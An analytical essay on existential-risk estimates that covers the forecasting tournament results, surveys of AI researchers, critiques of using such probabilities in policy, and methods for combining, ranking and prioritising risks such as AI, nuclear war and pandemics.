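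It is difficult to pay forecasters for accuracy when the answer will not be known until 2100, and impossible if humanity goes extinct. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, explains that the tournament used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. The rationale is that someone who reasons well about a question should also be able to predict what other careful people will conclude. The tournament also awarded prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

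A weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards forecasters for knowing their colleagues. The superforecasters outscored the experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their higher scores may be weak evidence of how well they judge the risk of extinction.

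### What the participants predicted

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table compares its median forecasts of extinction by 2100 with the Oxford survey's results and with Ord's figures for existential catastrophe. For each named threat, "experts" means specialists in that threat.

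| Cause | Superforecasters | Tournament experts | Oxford survey | Ord (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 2.05% | 3.3% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 19% | 17% |

The superforecasters also gave a 0.0043% chance of extinction from natural events such as asteroid impacts. Their estimates for all the named threats add up to less than half of the 1% they gave for total extinction risk in a separate question. The difference may be an allowance for unlisted threats, but the figures are medians, which do not have to add up to the median total.

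The disagreement was smaller for catastrophes. The superforecasters put the total chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9%, and the experts put it at 20%. For nuclear weapons the figures were 4% and 8%, and for AI they were 2.13% and 12%. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was more likely to cause extinction.

Dividing each group's estimate of the chance of extinction by its estimate of the chance of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often it expected a catastrophe to kill nearly everyone. For nuclear weapons, this is about 1 in 54 for the superforecasters and 1 in 15 for the experts. Their estimates of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe were within a factor of two, but their estimates for extinction differed more than sevenfold. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than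 about war. For AI, the ratios are about 1 in 6 and 1 in 4, so the two groups disagreed mostly about how likely a catastrophe was.

The figures for pathogens are the least reliable. The institute's funders worried that a debate about how to kill everyone with a virus might produce dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked about this risk only in separate surveys before and after the tournament. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 80, the widest gap in the table, but the groups had no chance to debate them, and only seven specialists completed the final survey. The gap is also hard to reconcile with the groups' other answers. Williams reports that they gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons, the main routes the tournament asked about. Either the experts had another route in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen,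 or at least one group had not connected its overall estimate with its forecasts for the individual routes.

Two estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, 0.4% and 3%, have circulated as findings of the Lancet Commission. After rounding, they match the tournament's medians for superforecasters and AI experts, so the Commission very probably took them from there. If so, they do not independently confirm the tournament's results, and they were four years old when the Commission presented its report. The participants made their final forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

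### Why argument barely narrowed the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even with money offered for persuading others.

On some questions, the experts and superforecasters had a common starting point. Most teams estimated from history that a natural disease kills more than 1% of the world's population within five years about once every 300 years, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. Both groups then lowered this because of vaccines, antibiotics and better hygiene, the experts to 8% and the superforecasters to 4%.

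Forecasters have much less to start from when estimating the risk of nuclear war. Participants could not agree whether the past frequency was zero, because no nuclear catastrophe has happened, or one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some counted near misses instead. Common Dreams reports that the Lancet Commission found 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, but the count is useful only with an estimate of how likely each was to lead to war. The world had an 81% chance of getting through all 21 if that likelihood was 1%, but only an 11% chance if it was 10%. Both are possible, and the higher figure would make the next close call about ten times as dangerous.

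Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about AI mostly over what very capable systems would do, and less over whether such systems would arrive this century. A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, down from about nine. Sceptics argued that killing people in remote places would be very difficult and not worth the effort for an AI system. More worried participants replied that there were many possible methods and that only one had to succeed.

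The people most and least worried about AI also expected similar things in the near future. The full report, as quoted by a reader of the institute's announcement, found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between them on 45 shorter-run indicators. Because their forecasts were so similar, near-term events could do little to show which side was right. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more strongly. One side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

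Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. The forecasts are consistent with biased reasoning, but also with a danger that really does come late, so they do not show which side was reasoning badly. The misjudgement of other people's views is better evidence, because the tournament could check it.

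Participants had more practical complaints. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was among those more worried about AI, wrote that the debate covered too many questions. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 each and encouraged them to look at more, but he would have preferred to spend the time on the few points that mattered most. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Others recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments, and working in teams where most people had anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

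A better format might have helped people understand one another, but they would probably still have disagreed. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4, and most did not want to change their forecasts. After reading the results, Alexander lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25%. This was still several times higher than either group's forecast, and he noted that superforecasters and experts had been just as unwilling to defer to each other.

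### What the short-range forecasts show

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 items had been settled by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models, and the experts 24.6%.

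The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, by a factor of at least 30.

Over all 38 items, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Neither group beat two very simple rules: predict no change, or extend the current trend. The institute attributes this to the fact that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer the tournament's medians to any one participant's number.

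The organisers most wanted to compare forecasters' short-range accuracy with their beliefs about extinction. The correlations were close to zero, so short-range accuracy gave readers little reason to side with either the optimists or the pessimists.

The superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, but this counts only modestly against their 0.38% estimate for AI, because they gave just 1% when told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Faster progress on mathematics problems shows that they were wrong about the speed of development, not whether they were wrong about the danger.

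Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either. The superforecasters put humanity's chance of surviving AI until then at 99.6%, and the experts put it at 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters' view by only 1.03 to 1.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The tournament's 3% for AI comes from 29 specialists. Katja Grace has led a series of much larger surveys and defends their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports on the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

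Their answers depended on the question. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, when asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be. When asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, between 41% and 51% gave it more than a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

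The latest round took place in December 2024. Hanania, a political commentator, reports that the median respondent put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more, with answers as high as 100%. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything and that outsiders have no consensus to follow.

These figures cover severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Humanity would count as severely disempowered if it permanently lost control of its future to AI systems, even if all eight billion people were alive and comfortable. Ord would call that outcome an existential catastrophe, so the median of 10% is closer in meaning to his 10% for unaligned AI than to the tournament's 3%.

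Selection could bias all these results. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has done much to promote concern about existential risk. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to find them worrying. The researcher surveys drew on a much broader group, but a reader of the AI Impacts announcement objected that only 15% of those invited had replied, and that unworried researchers may not have opened the survey. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about differences between those groups but doesn't show whether worried people within each group were more likely to answer.

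The surveys weaken the common suspicion that high estimates for AI come only from people already involved in existential risk. Thousands of ordinary AI researchers have given answers at least as high as those of the tournament's specialists, though they were asked a broader question.

### Judging very small probabilities

Most people have little practice in telling a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, and the median answer for extinction through nuclear weapons was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Many people probably chose the smallest whole number above zero. Taken literally, the first two figures would mean that the 20 years after 2030 add no risk.

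The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates. In an experiment described in the institute's full report, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk that were six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages. When a reader raised this in the discussion of the institute's announcement, an employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. He thought it would be smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader answered that even a much smaller effect could change the results completely. A fall of only two orders of magnitude would turn the experts' 3% into about 1 in 3,300.

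Asking for a percentage and asking for odds both influence the answer. People mostly see percentages used for events that might well happen, such as an election result, and long odds used for lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds, and mean the same thing.

Trained forecasters may also struggle with probabilities this small. Aird's database includes an estimate by Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has modelled nuclear winter. He put the chance that nobody would survive a war that sent 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Aird tentatively reads this as the chance of extinction if such a war happened. The superforecasters' medians imply about a 1 in 54 chance of extinction given any nuclear catastrophe, roughly 200 to 2,000 times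 higher. They were counting up to 5,000 survivors as extinction, and they may have allowed for larger arsenals later in the century. Even so, it is odd that a group known for its caution was so much more pessimistic than a specialist in nuclear winter. One possible explanation is that 0.074% simply felt like a very small number to them.

Errors of this kind affect the lowest-ranked risks in a catalogue most. An estimate of 10% can't be more than ten times too low, but one of 0.001% could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction and still look reasonable.

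### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that policymakers should not use the estimates for AI. They first published the piece in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026, adding in a preface that current estimates are no more rigorous than the earlier ones.

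Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. One is to reason from past cases, as an insurer does when it bases a premium on the accidents of similar drivers. The choice of comparison group might change the insurer's answer by 20%, which is tolerable. For extinction through AI, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

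Another way to estimate a risk is to deduce its probability from a reliable theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, which obey known physical laws, but there is no comparable theory of how advanced AI would behave, which leaves subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that readers tend to trust a number more than a verbal opinion, even when the number is only a guess, because most published probabilities come from some tested method.

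Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly about democracy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could be expected to accept. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would burden the companies and researchers who use them, and telling them "experts say 3%" does not explain why they should accept that burden. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academic forecasting or to companies using the results, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels on AI.

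The tournament evidence supports much of this. The two groups' median estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of eight, months of argument hardly changed their estimates, and accuracy on short-range questions gave no reason to prefer either group. Quoting either median as *the* probability of extinction claims far more than the participants knew.

But a government that refuses to use numbers still has to divide its budget and attention among threats. If it spends a thousand times more on one threat than on another, it has ranked them, and without stated estimates nobody can see or dispute the assumptions behind the ranking. Demanding a tested method would also exclude estimates for engineered pandemics and for the collapse of civilisation after a nuclear war, since no theory or run of past cases can supply those either. Policymakers would be left with estimates for asteroids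 and a few other well-measured hazards, which are among the least likely to end humanity this century.

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree that it should get extra resources. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought it far less dangerous than the experts did. When asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the threats, the superforecasters gave most to nuclear risk in their final answer. They apparently thought AI was neglected relative to its danger, which one can believe without knowing whether that danger is 0.4% or 3%.

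A low forecast is also a poor argument against precautions because, like Ord's 1 in 6, the participants' answers already account for the safety measures they expected governments and companies to take. A forecaster might give AI a 0.4% chance of causing extinction because she expects strict regulation, so her figure would not be a reason to forgo it. Williams lists this as a limitation and suggests asking forecasters in future to estimate the risk with and without particular policies.

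Narayanan and Kapoor's critique applies most strongly to policies with serious drawbacks that would be justified if the risk were 3% but not if it were 0.4%. A ban on openly releasing the most capable models could be one such policy, and a government can't yet tell from any survey which figure to use.

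## Adding up the risks and ranking them

Ord's total of 1 in 6 is lower than the sum of his rows, which is about 19%. Simple addition counts some possible futures twice. In a very unlucky century, a pandemic and an AI system might each have been enough to destroy humanity's potential, but that century should add only one catastrophe to the total. If the threats are independent, the correct method is to multiply the chances of surviving each one and subtract the result from one:

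total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Ord's estimates imply that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from AI, 96.7% from engineered pandemics, 96.7% from unforeseen threats and 98% from other human-made threats. Multiplying these by the chances of avoiding the smaller risks in his table gives 82.2%, so the total risk is 17.8%. Ord's own total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. The remaining gap may be only rounding, since lowering the AI risk from 10% to 8.7% would close it.

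### How correlation changes the total

The threats are probably not independent. *The Precipice* says to "expect some positive correlation between most pairs of risks" (quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*). Two risks are positively correlated if they tend to strike in the same possible futures. For example, governments that can't cooperate would probably handle both AI and engineered pathogens badly. This correlation makes the catastrophes overlap more, so the total risk is lower than if they were independent.

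Negative correlation between risks raises the total risk, because the catastrophes tend to happen in different futures. A powerful world government, for example, might make nuclear war less likely and permanent tyranny more likely.

Ord recommends checking how much this matters by trying the extreme cases. The table does so for his own rows.

| Assumption | Total risk | Saved by eliminating the AI risk | Saved by eliminating engineered pandemics |
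|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible overlap | 10% | 6.7 points | 0 points |
| Independence | 17.8% | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| No overlap | 19% | 10 points | 3.3 points |

The total changes by less than a factor of two, which is smaller than Ord's threefold margin of error for each row. The value of working on engineered pandemics changes much more. With the greatest possible overlap, a pandemic would destroy only futures that AI would have destroyed anyway, so preventing it would gain nothing. Nobody believes in a correlation that strong, but even a weaker one makes solving one problem alone less valuable and improving the factors common to both more valuable.

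The table in *The Precipice* also leaves some doubt about what each row means. A row could give the chance that its threat is the one that destroys humanity's potential. Since that can happen only once, no two rows could both come true, and simple addition would be right. Alternatively, a row could give the chance that its threat would destroy humanity's potential if no other threat did so first, in which case the rows can overlap. Ord's total fits this second reading better.

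### Moving a threat between rows

Whether AI-designed pathogens are counted under AI or under engineered pandemics can change the ranking of the risks, though not the true total. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird points out that Ord never says exactly what his AI estimate covers. It might include only systems that seize power for their own ends, or it might also include people misusing obedient systems, systems that make catastrophic mistakes, or AI that destabilises nuclear strategy.

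Suppose four of the AI row's ten percentage points come from hostile systems that would use an engineered pathogen. A compiler who classifies threats by weapon would move those four points to the pandemic row. Another compiler might think two-thirds of the pandemic row depends on people getting help from AI, and move that share to the AI row.

| | Ord's rows | Classified by weapon | All AI involvement under AI |
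|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 6% | 12.2% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| Sum | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Engineered pandemics rank first in the second column of figures but fall below both unforeseen threats and the other human-made ones in the third, although the evidence is the same in every column. With Ord's numbers, engineered pandemics overtake AI once more than a third of the AI risk moves to the pandemic row.

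### Why large risks deserve extra attention

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks, one of 90% and one of 10%. Its chance of surviving both is 10% × 90%, or 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Eliminating the smaller risk would lower the total by one percentage point, to 90%. Eliminating the larger would lower it by 81 points, to 10%. The larger risk is nine times as likely but 81 times as valuable to eliminate, because eliminating the smaller risk helps only if humanity also survives the larger one.

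Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, turn this into a rule for dividing a budget. They assume that spending v dollars on a threat raises the chance of surviving it from s to s + av, where a is the increase per dollar. The goal is to maximize the product of the survival chances. An extra dollar spent on a threat multiplies that product by 1 + a/s, so it should go to the threat with the highest a/s. A lower chance of surviving a threat is therefore a reason to spend more on it. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is 3.6% and 4% × 80% is 3.2%.

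People don't find this intuitive. In the first experiment, 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three threats, knowing how likely each disaster was and how far the money would reduce it. They rightly gave more to the threats that money would reduce most, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive.

The adjustment hardly matters for risks as small as Ord's, as he notes in an appendix. On his estimates, reducing AI risk by one percentage point is worth only about 7% more than reducing the risk from engineered pandemics by one point. The adjustment matters a great deal to somebody who thinks AI has a 90% chance of ending humanity's prospects. They should value progress on every threat independent of AI about a ninth as much as Ord does, since humanity would usually not be around to benefit.

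### Risk factors

A table of direct causes leaves out conditions that make several of them worse. To compare such a risk factor with the rows, Ord asks how much the total risk would fall if the factor were as low as it could be:

contribution of a factor = P(existential catastrophe, with the factor at its present level) − P(existential catastrophe, with the factor at its minimum)

A security factor, the opposite of a risk factor, is a condition that lowers the total risk. Its potential is how much the total risk would fall if people raised the factor from its present level to its maximum. Ord's examples include peace between great powers and strong institutions for managing existential risk, and he thinks education and prosperity probably count too.

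Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that ruling out war between great powers for the next century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. If great-power war had a row in Ord's table, it would come fifth, just behind the row for other human-made risks. It would be about 17 times the size of the nuclear war row and more than 160 times the total for natural risks. The seven rows below it add up to about 0.3%.

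Eliminating nuclear war would lower the total by only 0.1 points, so at least 1.5 of the 1.7 points must come from other rows. Ord argues that countries without the threat of war would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. They would have less reason, for example, to develop pathogens for military use or to rush AI systems into service before a rival did. The figure is therefore mostly a judgement about how rivalry affects AI and biotechnology, and the history of wars provides little evidence on that.

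Ord argued in his 2024 talk that the threat of war had grown since Russia invaded Ukraine, though he still judged the situation less dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis. If he is right that the threat has grown, so has war's contribution to the total risk.

Climate change has a row of its own and is also a risk factor. Ord's rough guess is that it contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points as a risk factor, mainly because it strains relations between countries and uses up attention and goodwill they need for other problems. The size of this contribution depends on which other risks climate change raises. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, which would make an existential natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts the risk of such a pandemic at 1 in 10,000, so the warming would add only about 1 in 22,000. But if the ordinary strain from climate change made the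 risks from AI and engineered pandemics a tenth higher than they would otherwise be, it would add about 1.2 points, slightly more than the top of Ord's range. He mentioned an increase of that size as a possibility, not an estimate. He also said that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change matters much more than he does, largely as a risk factor.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI systems far short of human-level intelligence could also raise other risks. A military race over AI could make war more likely, and AI surveillance could give governments more power over their citizens. Some of the danger from AI may therefore be counted in Ord's rows for nuclear war and dystopia. The paper describes how AI could raise these risks but does not estimate by how much, and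 it does not cover how AI could lower them.

The contributions of risk factors overlap, so a compiler can compare them with one another and with the risks listed in the catalogue but shouldn't add them to the total.

Ord calls the idea dangerous as well as useful. Almost any good cause affects existential risk, so people can tell themselves that whatever they already wanted to do is important for humanity's survival. Better education may well be a large security factor, but millions of people already work on it, so one more person would make very little difference.

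### From probability to priority

To turn probabilities into priorities, Ord uses three criteria that are common in effective altruism: importance, tractability and neglectedness. For existential risks, they can be multiplied:

risk reduction per dollar = (size of the risk) × (share of it removed by a 1% increase in spending) × (percentage increase in spending that a dollar buys)

The first term is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. An extra dollar increases total spending on a problem by a larger percentage when few people are spending anything on it.

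The example below compares two invented threats. Threat B is a tenth as likely as Threat A.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
| Present yearly spending | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Cost of spending 10% more | $100 million | $2 million |
| Share of the risk this would remove | 1% | 2% |
| Reduction in total risk | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |
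| Reduction per $1 million | 0.001 points | 0.01 points |

The next million dollars would do ten times as much good if spent on Threat B rather than Threat A. This advantage would shrink as B's budget grew, because each further 10% would cost more. If nothing else changed, the two threats would be equally good uses of additional money once spending on B reached $200 million, a fifth of the spending on A.

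Ord thinks comets may now deserve more of the effort that goes into studying asteroids and comets. NASA usually estimates that comets are about a hundred times less likely than asteroids to hit the Earth, though Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chances are similar for objects 10 km across. Astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids, so searching for more can achieve little. Few people have worked on comets, which are faster, harder to see and harder to deflect. Ord doesn't know what astronomers should do about them, however, and if nobody can find a method, the difficulty of making progress could cancel out the advantage of working on a neglected risk.

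A heavily funded subject can also contain neglected questions. Ord doubts that adding one more person to a million climate marchers would make much difference. But he thinks it would be extremely valuable to research how likely extreme warming is and what effects it would have.

### When nobody knows what is tractable

Ord does not estimate how tractable each threat is. He proposes that if people have no idea which threats are easier to reduce, the world should divide its resources in proportion to the size of each risk. *A critique of The Precipice*, written for a contest in criticising influential texts, objects that he gives no argument for this principle and that it is only a conjecture in its source.

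The principle does follow if each doubling of spending on a threat removes the same share of its original risk, whichever threat it is. The benefit of an extra dollar is then proportional to p/x, where p is the original risk and x is the money already going to the threat. Moving money from a threat with a lower p/x to one with a higher p/x does more good, so the best division makes p/x equal for all threats. Spending on each threat is then proportional to its risk.

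Going by Ord's table, about $53 of every $100 would then go to AI, $18 to engineered pandemics and 50 cents to nuclear war. Another $18 would go to unforeseen threats, which nobody can work on directly. Aird suggests that the best ways to reduce these are probably broad, such as improving how institutions make decisions. A budget based on the rows alone would also leave out peace between great powers, which has no row.

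The assumption of equal tractability is doubtful. According to *A critique of The Precipice*, scientists understand biological threats fairly well, and many of the remaining problems are matters of engineering and regulation. They understand in less detail how an AI catastrophe would happen. Assuming Ord's estimates and equal current spending on the two risks, biosecurity would be the better investment if extra money removed more than three times as large a share of its risk as of AI risk, which is quite possible.

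The critique also considers setting the probabilities aside. It proposes first strengthening the supplies of food, water, medicine and energy that survivors of any disaster would need, and turning to specific threats only when this resilience has reached an acceptable level. This would also help against disasters that no catalogue lists. But the proposal does not define the acceptable level, and choosing one requires some idea of how likely the disasters are. Stored food would also do little against a permanent tyranny or a hostile AI system that was still operating.

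### Soon, sudden and sharp

Other things being equal, Ord would give priority to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. A soon risk could strike in the next few years, before a later and perhaps wiser generation can deal with it. A sudden risk leaves little time to respond once it begins. A sharp risk is unlikely to be preceded by smaller disasters of the same kind. Nuclear war could begin today and escalate within hours. The worst effects of climate change are further away and would develop over decades, with plenty of warning.

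*A critique of The Precipice* imagines two people arguing over which risk to prioritise. One picks AI because catastrophe is more probable and may come without warning. The other picks nuclear war because it could come sooner and would leave the survivors more vulnerable to other threats. *The Precipice* offers no rule for weighing these considerations, so each person can choose the ones that support a conclusion they already hold.

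Adding points for sharpness to Ord's estimates would count the same thing twice. The estimates already allow for how he expects people to respond, so a threat that gives no warning should already have a higher probability for that reason. Sharpness also helps to predict future spending, because governments will probably spend more on a threat after a small disaster, while a sharp threat may stay neglected until it is too late. Soonness limits how long people can wait to learn more before they act. Both considerations help to decide when to spend, but a compiler can't sensibly turn them into points and add them to a probability.

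### Three ways to rank the same threats

The order also depends on what the compiler is trying to prevent. The table ranks five threats by Ord's estimated chance of existential catastrophe, by the chance of killing a tenth of humanity, and by the Lancet Commission's estimate of avoidable DALYs. For AI and nuclear war, the second column gives the tournament's median forecasts, superforecasters first and experts second. The other entries in that column are upper limits. The limit for pandemics comes from the forecasts of a natural disease that kills more than 1% of people, and the other two come from how often large eruptions and asteroid impacts happen.

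| Threat | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Death of a tenth of humanity this century | Avoidable DALYs to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% or 12% | 10.4 billion (malicious use) |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% or 8% | 9.35 billion |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | Under 4% or under 8% | At least 1 billion |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.01% | Under 0.6% | Left out as too unlikely |
| Asteroids | 0.0001% | Under 0.02% | Left out as too unlikely |

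AI and nuclear war rank above the two geological and astronomical threats on every measure. AI is further ahead of nuclear war the more a measure focuses on the complete loss of humanity's future. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war. In DALYs, AI is only about 11% ahead of nuclear war and no higher than obesity, which Ord's table omits. The experts thought AI was 50% more likely than nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity, but the superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to do so.

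Natural pandemics matter more on the second measure than on the first. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the diseases Europeans carried to the Americas may have killed about 10% of the world's population, roughly the same share as the Black Death. Medicine is much better now, and the American epidemics took far longer than the five years that the tournament allowed, so these cases don't give a rate for this century. But they show that a natural disease can kill on this scale, which no war or AI system has done.

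Comparing different people's estimates of the same measure is a harder test of a ranking. The superforecasters, the tournament's experts and the participants in the 2008 Oxford survey all made AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, although their estimates for AI differ by a factor of 13. The ranking of AI above nuclear war is one of the more robust results in the literature, but Ord's ratio of 100 between the two risks is not. However, Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million for AI would put it below even asteroids.

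The ranking of pathogens varies more. Ord rates the risk from engineered pandemics 33 times as high as the risk from nuclear war. The experts and the Oxford participants rate pathogens about twice as high as nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters rate them one-sixth as high. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, Broad and Metz quote the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who considers it "no contest" that an escaped virus is a greater worry than an escaped AI system. He was comparing events that kill millions, which is again a different measure. They also quote James Hammitt of Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, who says that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. If so, intuitive rankings probably exaggerate the risk from AI relative to nuclear weapons, which people have lived with for 81 years.

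A ranking also tends to exaggerate the threat that comes first. Suppose that ten threats each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and that every estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a more than 99.9% chance that at least one estimate is too high, which would put a threat at 1 in 100 at the top of the list. The error is largest for the threats with the weakest evidence, which in Ord's table are those in the top rows. A careful compiler would therefore move the most speculative estimates some way towards a typical value before ranking them. Nobody has a good way to decide what is typical for an existential threat, so the size of the correction is also a guess.

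### Counting only people alive today

Many arguments for reducing existential risk rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Some of the precautions they support are worth their cost even to someone who gives those people no weight.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines the risk that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York would create a hypothetical form of matter that could consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below 1 in 50 million over ten years, and called this a safe and stringent limit. Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. That is an upper limit, and theory gave strong reasons to think the true risk was far smaller. But few people would accept an experiment on the grounds that it would kill no more than 120 bystanders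 on average. Kent calculates that matching the usual policy on radiation hazards would require a risk of at most about 1 in a million billion per year, even if future lives count for nothing. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war works out at about 1 in 100,000 per year, ten billion times higher than that limit.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply similar reasoning to government budgets in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis, which considers the present population, would already justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The United States has about 340 million people, so lowering the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, close to the values American agencies use to assess safety rules, preventing them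 is worth about $3.4 trillion.

The argument still depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether a policy would reduce that risk. If Thorstad's estimate of the risk from AI is right, eliminating it entirely would prevent only 68 expected American deaths, a benefit valued at $680 million.

Counting only present lives also changes what is worth preventing. A war that killed a billion people would matter a great deal even if civilisation could recover, while a permanent dystopia that killed nobody would not count as a loss of life. The superforecasters' figures imply at least 37 million expected deaths worldwide from nuclear catastrophes by 2100, only about 6 million of them from wars that ended in extinction. For AI the minimum is about 44 million, of which 30 million would come from extinction. The two threats are therefore nearly equal by this measure, although the same forecasters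 thought AI five times as likely to end humanity.

Some precautions lose nearly all their value if only people alive today are counted. A sealed refuge for a few thousand people might allow the species to survive a pandemic that killed everyone else, but it would save fewer than one in a million of the people now alive. A government that counted only its present citizens would have little reason to build it, though someone who cares about future generations might think it well worth the cost.

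## Extending the ranking from one century to several

Ord's table covers 100 years. If humanity faced the same 1 in 6 risk in every century, its chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe would be 58% after three centuries, 16% after ten and about 1 in 83 million after a hundred.

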